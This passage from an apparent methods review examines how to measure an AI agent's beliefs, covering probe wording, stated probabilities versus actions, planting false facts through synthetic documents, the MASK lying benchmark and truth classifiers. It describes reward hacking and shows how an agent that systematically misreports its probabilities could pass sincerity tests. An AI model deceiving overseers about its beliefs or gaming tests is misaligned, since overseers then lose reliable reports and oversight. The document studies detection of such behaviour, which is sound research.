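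Later researchers also described *reprioritisation*, in which people change how much weight they give to different parts of a concept. *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods* reports competing views on whether these categories explain why the meaning of an answer changes or only how it changes. The engineer's checks can't settle that, because a shift in the answers about the fire shows that something other than evidence about the outage is moving the score, but not what caused the shift.

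### What pooling hides

Asking the question in many ways makes a result less dependent on one wording. Yang did this to find out which of three claims each agent thought more likely before it saw any data. There were three pairs of claims, each shown in both orders, with nine versions of the question and three phrasings of the claims, which makes 3 × 2 × 9 × 3 = 162 comparisons per topic. The nine versions included "Which claim do you think is more likely, all else equal?" and a request to bet on one claim. Yang pooled the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each claim a strength *θ* such that

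P(agent chooses *j* over *k*) = exp(*θⱼ*) / [exp(*θⱼ*) + exp(*θₖ*)].

The difference between two claims' strengths is the log-odds of choosing one over the other, so it measures only relative support. An agent can consistently choose one claim over another while assigning both a low probability.

Pooled strengths, like the averages of Scherrer and colleagues, can hide disagreement between wordings. If an agent always chooses claim A under six of the nine versions and claim B under the other three, its pooled log-odds of choosing A are about 0.7, the same as for an agent that chooses A two-thirds of the time under every version. Researchers should also report the results for each version.

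Roy (2025), in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, kept the different forms separate but discarded the direction of change. In this experiment, one model with a persona argued about a statement from a dataset of tweets on the war in Ukraine, and another model with a persona answered questions about the statement before and after reading the argument. There were five forms: two asked for a level of agreement that the statement was true or false, two asked yes-or-no questions about the same things, and one asked "true or false". Roy calculated a score from 0 to 1 for each form from the model's output probabilities. The five scores were then rescaled to add up to 1, giving a list *P* before the argument and a list *Q* after it. The measure of persuasion is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*,

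½KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½KL(*Q* ‖ *M*), with *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2,

where KL(*P* ‖ *M*) is the sum of *Pᵢ* ln(*Pᵢ*/*Mᵢ*) over the five forms.

This measure is 0 when the two lists are the same and grows as they differ more, but swapping *P* and *Q* leaves it unchanged. In Roy's illustration, the scores go from 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, which gives a divergence of about 0.17. An argument that caused the reverse change would also get 0.17. The arguing model was free to support or oppose the statement, so a high divergence doesn't show whether the listener moved towards the argument or away from it. Because the scores are rescaled, the divergence would also be zero if all five scores doubled.

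Keeping the questions constant rules out a change of format as the cause of any difference. Roy also concludes from it that the argument alone must be responsible, but without a control text, the effect of the argument's content can't be separated from the effect of having any long passage in the prompt.

Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out when averaged over topics. In the reading task of Geng and colleagues, Grok 4 changed sides on 14 to 28 percent of 51 political questions after each of seven progressive texts, but its average movement on the 0-to-100 scale was between −1.0 and 1.2 points. After the conservative texts, it changed sides on 16 to 51 percent of the questions and moved 10 to 56 points on average.

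The ratings formula may be part of the explanation. It counts a change as positive if the rating moves against the model's first rating and negative if it moves further in the same direction. Suppose a text moves every rating ten points to the left. The change counts as +10 on questions where the model started on the right and −10 where it started on the left. If the two groups are the same size, the average is zero, although every answer moved the same way. Many forced choices may also have flipped on questions where the model was close to neutral, so the ratings did not have to move far.

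The same formula can show a change when none happened. If a model answers 30 or 70 at random, whatever it has read, its second rating will be 50 on average. The formula then gives an average change of +20, whether the first rating was 30 or 70. Using one set of repeats to decide which side the model starts on, and a separate set to measure its starting point, would remove this error.

### No format is neutral

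Every format influences the answer, so no combination of formats can reveal the *level* of an agent's belief independently of the question. In the invented example, the log-odds before the dump were −0.85 with the direct query and 0.20 with the list-first query. The agent's "real" level may be −0.85, with the list adding 1.05, or 0.20, with the direct query subtracting 1.05. It may also lie between these values or outside their range. All of these possibilities predict the same answers, so repeating the queries can't distinguish between them.

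The change in log-odds doesn't depend on which constant the engineer assigns to each format, because the constant cancels when she subtracts the log-odds before the dump from the log-odds after it. The dump raised the log-odds by 0.85 in one format and 0.90 in the other, or by somewhat less once she subtracts the controls. She can therefore report a change that both formats share, but she should report a level only with the question that produced it, as in "50 percent of replies were 'yes' to the direct query".

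Even when different formats show the same change, a shared bias can be the cause. Both formats in the example end with the same yes-or-no question, so a growing tendency to say "yes" would raise both scores. Comparing them with the control branch corrects for that tendency only if irrelevant text increases it as much as the dump does. Asking the opposite question is another way to check for it. Adding a format with a different kind of answer, such as a numerical probability, also makes a shared bias less likely, and evidence from the agent's actions makes it even less likely.

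### What to disclose

Readers can judge such an experiment only if the researcher reports:

- the exact text of every probe, including the answer options, their order and the output format;
- the model version, the sampling settings and whether response caching was on;
- what each saved state contained, and the full evidence and control texts;
- the number of separate runs and the number of answers per cell in each run;
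- the result and noise floor for every cell, including the controls, before any pooling;
- the scoring scale and the rules for refusals, invalid replies and answers at 0 or 1;
- whether the intervals treat runs or single answers as independent;
- which comparisons the researcher planned before seeing the answers.

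## Checking stated beliefs against actions and harder questions

An agent's answers may agree across question formats and still share a bias. For example, a persona that plays down software faults could make an agent express doubt, in every format, that a release is faulty, yet the agent might still roll back the release a minute later. A stated belief should therefore also predict other behavior, such as the agent's actions or its answers to questions that involve the claim only indirectly.

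### Reports and decisions about the same patients

Yamin and colleagues compared language models' stated probabilities with their decisions on four diagnostic tasks. Two tasks used real data on heart disease and diabetes, and two used probability models of fever and crying in children that a pediatric expert had built. The models tested were GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1, and Llama 4 Scout. Each task had 200 cases with known outcomes, and each model answered every case five times.

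The model read a description of a patient and gave the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate context, it read the same description and answered two questions about whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. The researchers turned these two answers into one of three actions: diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

A researcher can use the tests without knowing the agent's goals. The tests assume only that the agent tends to choose actions that are worthwhile given its beliefs, with some randomness, and that an action's value depends on the patient's true condition and not on other details in the description.

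The first test is whether the stated probability contains everything the agent's action reveals about the truth. If *θ* is the true condition, *p* the stated probability and *a* the action, then

P(*θ* | *p*, *a*) = P(*θ* | *p*).

Once *p* is known, the action should carry no further information about *θ*. For an invented example of a failure, suppose the engineer tests her agent on 200 past outages and it gives the release a probability of 0.60 every time.

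| Agent's action | Outages | Release was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rolled back the release | 100 | 80 |
| Checked the database first | 100 | 40 |

The release caused 120 of the 200 outages, so the agent's stated probability of 0.60 is perfectly calibrated. But the agent states 0.60 whether or not it rolls the release back, so someone who watches what it does can predict more accurately, using 0.80 after a rollback and 0.40 otherwise. This reduces the mean squared error from 0.24 to 0.20, or by 17 percent.

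Yamin and colleagues ran this test in two ways. They first estimated the *conditional mutual information* between action and truth, which is zero if the action adds no information about the truth beyond the stated probability. This estimate was reliably above zero for all 16 combinations of model and task. They then trained a statistical model to predict the truth from the stated probability, with and without the action.

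| Model | Average reduction in error from adding the action |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% |

The reduction was reliably above zero in 8 of the 16 combinations. It averaged 16.3 percent on the heart disease task and 2.1 percent on the fever task. The three stronger models' reports therefore left something out, but usually not much.

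Random variation in an agent's reports can make it fail the test even if it isn't hiding anything. If its stated probability for one case varies between 0.5 and 0.7, a separately sampled action gives a second, independent reading of how the model assesses that case, which can add information to a single report. The engineer can reduce this noise by averaging several reports on each case before running the test. If the action still adds information, noise in the reports is probably not the main reason for the failure.

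Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't remove the failures either. Replacing every 0.60 with a more accurate number can't separate two groups of cases that both received 0.60.

The "actions" in this experiment were also rather similar to stated beliefs. The decision prompt asked whether the patient was likely to have the condition, and nothing depended on the answer, so the experiment partly compared answers to a numerical question with answers to a yes-or-no one. A rollback in a simulated system would be a stronger check.

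### Actions that follow the report

The second test is whether actions shift in order as the stated probability rises. With three actions, no single action has to become steadily more common, as in this invented example.

| Stated probability | Rule out | Defer | Diagnose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0.90 |

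Deferral becomes more common and then less common, but the overall pattern is orderly. To capture this, each action gets a weight *d*ₐ between 0 and 1 for how much more it is worth when the condition is present than when it is absent. If *q*ₐ(*p*) is the share of action *a* at stated probability *p*, the score is

Σₐ *q*ₐ(*p*) *d*ₐ.

The table uses weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the score rises by 0.40 at each step. Yamin and colleagues sorted the stated probabilities into five groups and searched for the weights that maximized the smallest step. If even the best weights leave a negative step, the actions don't follow the report in any consistent order.

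The smallest step was reliably positive in 9 of the 16 combinations and compatible with zero in 6. In the remaining one, Llama on the fever task, it was reliably but only slightly negative (−0.011). No model had a reliably positive result on diabetes.

Because the weights are chosen to fit the data, this test accepts any consistent relationship between stated probability and action, whatever its direction. An agent that diagnosed the condition *less* often as its stated probability rose would pass. An engineer who knows what each action is for should check the direction separately.

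Yamin and colleagues also varied the probability question by telling the models that their answers would be scored by squared error. Answers to repeats of the original prompt had a mean standard deviation of 0.0965, so two independent answers to that prompt would have a root-mean-square difference of about √2 × 0.0965 = 0.136. The difference between answers to the original and new prompts was smaller, at 0.1228. Overall, there is no sign that the new wording mattered.

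Llama is the exception, because its answers differed by 0.218 between prompts, while noise alone would produce a difference of 0.136. For GPT-5 at high effort, the difference between prompts (0.070) was smaller than the standard deviation within one prompt (0.089). Independent answers shouldn't give that result, so these comparisons are only rough.

### Why passing does not prove sincerity

An agent that reports random numbers and acts at random passes the first test, because its actions contain no information about the truth. The second test can detect it, because its actions don't change with its reports.

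An agent that misreports systematically can pass both checks. Suppose it halves every probability before reporting it and rolls back the release whenever its unhalved estimate is above 0.5. Each report corresponds to exactly one estimate, so the action adds no information beyond the report, and rollbacks still become more common as the reports rise. Its reports and actions look the same as those of an honest agent that rolls back above 0.25 because it strongly prefers to avoid a long outage.

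Yamin and colleagues prove that this limit is general. If an agent passes both tests, some nearly rational agent that sincerely held the stated beliefs could have produced the same data. The tested agent may be different, and the researchers note that a sophisticated deceiver could pass.

An agent can pass the decision tests and still state probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. If it gives a patient a 0.5 probability of being a smoker, and a probability of disease of 0.6 for smokers and 0.2 for nonsmokers, its overall probability of disease should be 0.4. The models usually broke this rule by much more than a statistical baseline did, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily follow it well.

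### Planted facts

Researchers can also test a stated belief by checking how much it affects a model's other answers. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false claims in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one at a time, and checked which of its other answers changed. They compared three ways of planting a claim: a persuasive system prompt, a direct edit to the model's weights, and training on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the claim as true.

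One false claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The tests went well beyond asking for the temperature.

| Test | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Open question | Discuss the claim in its own words |
| Downstream task | Write code for a smart oven |
| Causal implication | Describe temperature safety rules in a commercial bakery |
| Rough estimate | Work out a bakery's equipment maintenance budget |
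| Self-scrutiny | Answer after a warning that its training included something false |
| Critique | Find the errors in a text that assumes the claim |
| Debate | Respond to another model's objections over four turns |

Prompted models and document-trained models both used the false claims in tasks and when answering indirect questions. When challenged, prompted models often dropped a claim, but document-trained models mostly kept it unless the claim contradicted basic science. Editing the weights worked poorly in all of these tests.

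An agent's view of an outage comes from its context, as the prompted models' beliefs did, so it may change just as easily when challenged. An agent should change its mind when a challenge contains a good argument, so this isn't always a flaw. But a challenge is also a prompt and has its own effects on the answer, such as the drift towards "no" that Huang and Zhang found under pushback.

One of the document-trained models had learned a false inverse-cube law of gravity, in which doubling the distance cuts the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. It used this law to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues asked it to critique a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. A request to find errors implies that the text contains some, whereas a physics problem gives the model no reason to question the law. A researcher with only one of these results would have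 drawn the wrong conclusion about the other, so an accurate description of the model's beliefs includes both.

Longer reasoning made little difference to planted beliefs in a second model, even when the model was told to look for contradictions. But that model rarely reversed conclusions it reached early on, so the fact that a belief survives long reasoning is weak evidence that it is well founded or deeply held.

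### A high belief rate and its limits

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make prompted beliefs deeper. They trained a small Qwen model on documents about false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. This was meant to make the model treat any new claim in the tag as its own knowledge. Their *belief rate* is the share of replies that follow the claim without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions about unfamiliar claims, the belief rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

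The low starting figure depends on excluding replies that cited the prompt. In a smaller test, the original model followed the claim in 30 percent of replies, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8 percent. Counting both kinds of reply would have given a much higher starting rate and a smaller gain.

The belief was also weaker than one would expect from the headline figure. When a user objected twice, the model stood by the claim less often than models trained on documents about that one claim. In further training, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for following the claim without mentioning the tag. They warn that this trains the model to score well on their own measure, so it may have learned to stop citing the prompt without believing the claim any more deeply. A developer who rewards an agent for particular answers to a belief probe has the same problem.

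A model can pass a wide range of belief tests and then behave unexpectedly in later training. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in a test instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this can start behaving badly in unrelated situations. A prompt that describes hacking as acceptable during training can prevent this, so the researchers tried teaching models the same idea beforehand with about 56,000 synthetic documents.

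The model endorsed the planted belief when asked directly, applied it in related tasks, defended it in debate and judged its own hacking more favourably. But after training taught it to hack coding tests, its combined misalignment score was between 0.37 and 0.55 in every run, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. Putting the belief in the prompt kept the score about as low as in models that never learned to hack.

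Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents changed what the model expressed but didn't break an older association between hacking and bad behaviour, and may have strengthened it. In support, they found that documents could create a new association between hacking and a style of moral reasoning, and that later training followed it. They tested one model in one training environment. Later training also may not test belief at all, since a person can sincerely think something is permitted and still pick up bad habits from doing it.

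### What a consistency filter leaves out

In the MASK benchmark, Ren and colleagues compare a model's statement under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. They count a contradiction as a lie only if the neutral answers agree with one another, so that they don't mistake inconsistent answers for a firm belief.

The filter is strict, however. Suppose an agent answers "yes" to each of five neutral questions with probability 0.9, independently. All five answers agree with probability 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵ = 0.59, so the filter records "no belief" 41 percent of the time even though the agent strongly favors "yes". An agent that answered at random would still pass 6 percent of the time. The filter is most likely to discard moderate confidence, which a good agent should have halfway through an investigation.

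The filter also affects comparisons between models. Larger models pass it more often, so more of their contradictions can count as lies. Among the models that Ren and colleagues tested in early 2025, those trained with more computing power had lower honesty scores (a rank correlation of −0.60). The correlation weakened when the researchers excluded cases with no belief, and disappeared when they also used a stricter measure that counted any lie in ten attempts.

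Consistent answers can still misreport what a model believes, and Smith and colleagues point out that rephrasing a question does not help when the model is keeping up a lie. MASK's neutral questions also come in a separate context from the pressure prompt, so that prompt may have changed what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. By contrast, telling models "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always ended the personas in MASK's own prompts. A contradiction between answers in the two contexts may therefore be due to a lie, a change of belief or role-play.

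MASK has no neutral questions for one group of prompts, because those prompts supply the facts. This group is the closest to the situation of an agent reading logs. MASK assumes that the model believes what it has read in these prompts, but the engineer wants to find out whether it does.

### Reading internal states

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for evidence that doesn't depend on its answers. A common tool is a *truth classifier*, a simple statistical model that learns to separate true statements from false ones using the language model's internal activations. Interpretability researchers also call this a probe, but it is unrelated to a belief probe, which is a question put to the model.

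Slocum and colleagues trained such a classifier on general knowledge and applied it to the planted claims. For both prompted and document-trained models, the classifier usually labeled the planted claim true and the original fact false, except when the claim was wildly implausible. Yet the prompted models often dropped the same claims when challenged. The classifier may detect what a model treats as true in the current context, which can differ from what the model would keep asserting when challenged.

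They then trained a stricter classifier to tell planted falsehoods from truths, testing it each time on a claim it hadn't seen. It caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones planted with documents. Even when the classifier succeeds, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves the claim, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the classifier may have picked up traces of that.

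Sutradhar and Roger used a different readout, the *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations in the middle of the network into words. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in this readout while the model repeated a planted claim. The signal was strong in the original model, but in the trained model it was about as weak as it was for true facts. This suggests that the trained model wasn't representing the claim as false internally. But the trained model also had a weaker signal than the original for false statements outside the tag, so the training may have weakened the signal in general.

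A readout can also miss a belief that has no single internal marker. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often uses a certain kind of attack, even though no component of the program represents that attack, because each instance arises separately from the program's search. Similarly, an agent might act as if the release caused the outage without having an internal state that a classifier could find.

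Before relying on a readout, the engineer should test it on past outages and check that it rises with evidence of known strength. She should also apply it to both a claim and its negation, because a general tendency towards "yes" or "no", like the one Armstrong found inside models, could otherwise be mistaken for belief.

### When the evidence disagrees

An agent that reports a 0.30 probability that the release is at fault may not be contradicting itself if it rolls the release back. If its goal is to minimise downtime, a rollback is worthwhile whenever *pL* > *C*, where *p* is the probability that the release is at fault, *L* is the number of minutes of downtime a rollback saves if it is, and *C* is the number of minutes the rollback itself causes. If a rollback adds 5 minutes and could save 60, any probability above about 0.083 justifies it.

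The engineer can learn more by varying the time lost to a rollback in separate simulated copies. If the agent rolls back when it would lose 10, 20 or 30 minutes but not 40, it is acting as if the probability were between 0.50 and 0.67, and the gap between that range and its stated 0.30 needs an explanation. This inference holds only if she is right about the agent's goal. As Smith and colleagues note, it is much harder to identify a language model's goals than an animal's, and an agent that avoids rollbacks may simply have learned to be cautious.

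When the agent's report, its actions and the internal readout conflict, she shouldn't just go with the majority, because each can be wrong for different reasons. The table lists some likely explanations and what to check next.

| Report | Action fits the claim? | Internal readout | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts it | Yes | True | The persona or question lowers the report | Change the persona or format |
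| Doubts it | Yes | False | The action is worthwhile even at a low probability | Vary the cost of acting |
| Believes it | No | True | A rule, another goal or a missing ability blocks the action | Remove the obstacle in a copy |
| Believes it | No | False | The agent is role-playing, complying or deceiving | Change what it gains by saying so |
| Believes it | Yes | False | The readout fails here, or the agent is going along with its context | Test the readout on known claims, then challenge the agent |

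Deception needs the most evidence, because a mismatch between what an agent reports and how it acts could also come from noise, a persona or a badly worded question. The engineer would have to show that the report changes with what the agent stands to gain from misleading her, while its actions continue to follow a different belief.

If she can't resolve the conflict, she can report each result with the method that produced it: "The agent gave the release a probability of 0.30, but its rollbacks were consistent with a probability between 0.50 and 0.67." When she decides whether to let the agent work on the live server, she should give the rollbacks more weight, because they are closer to what it will do there.
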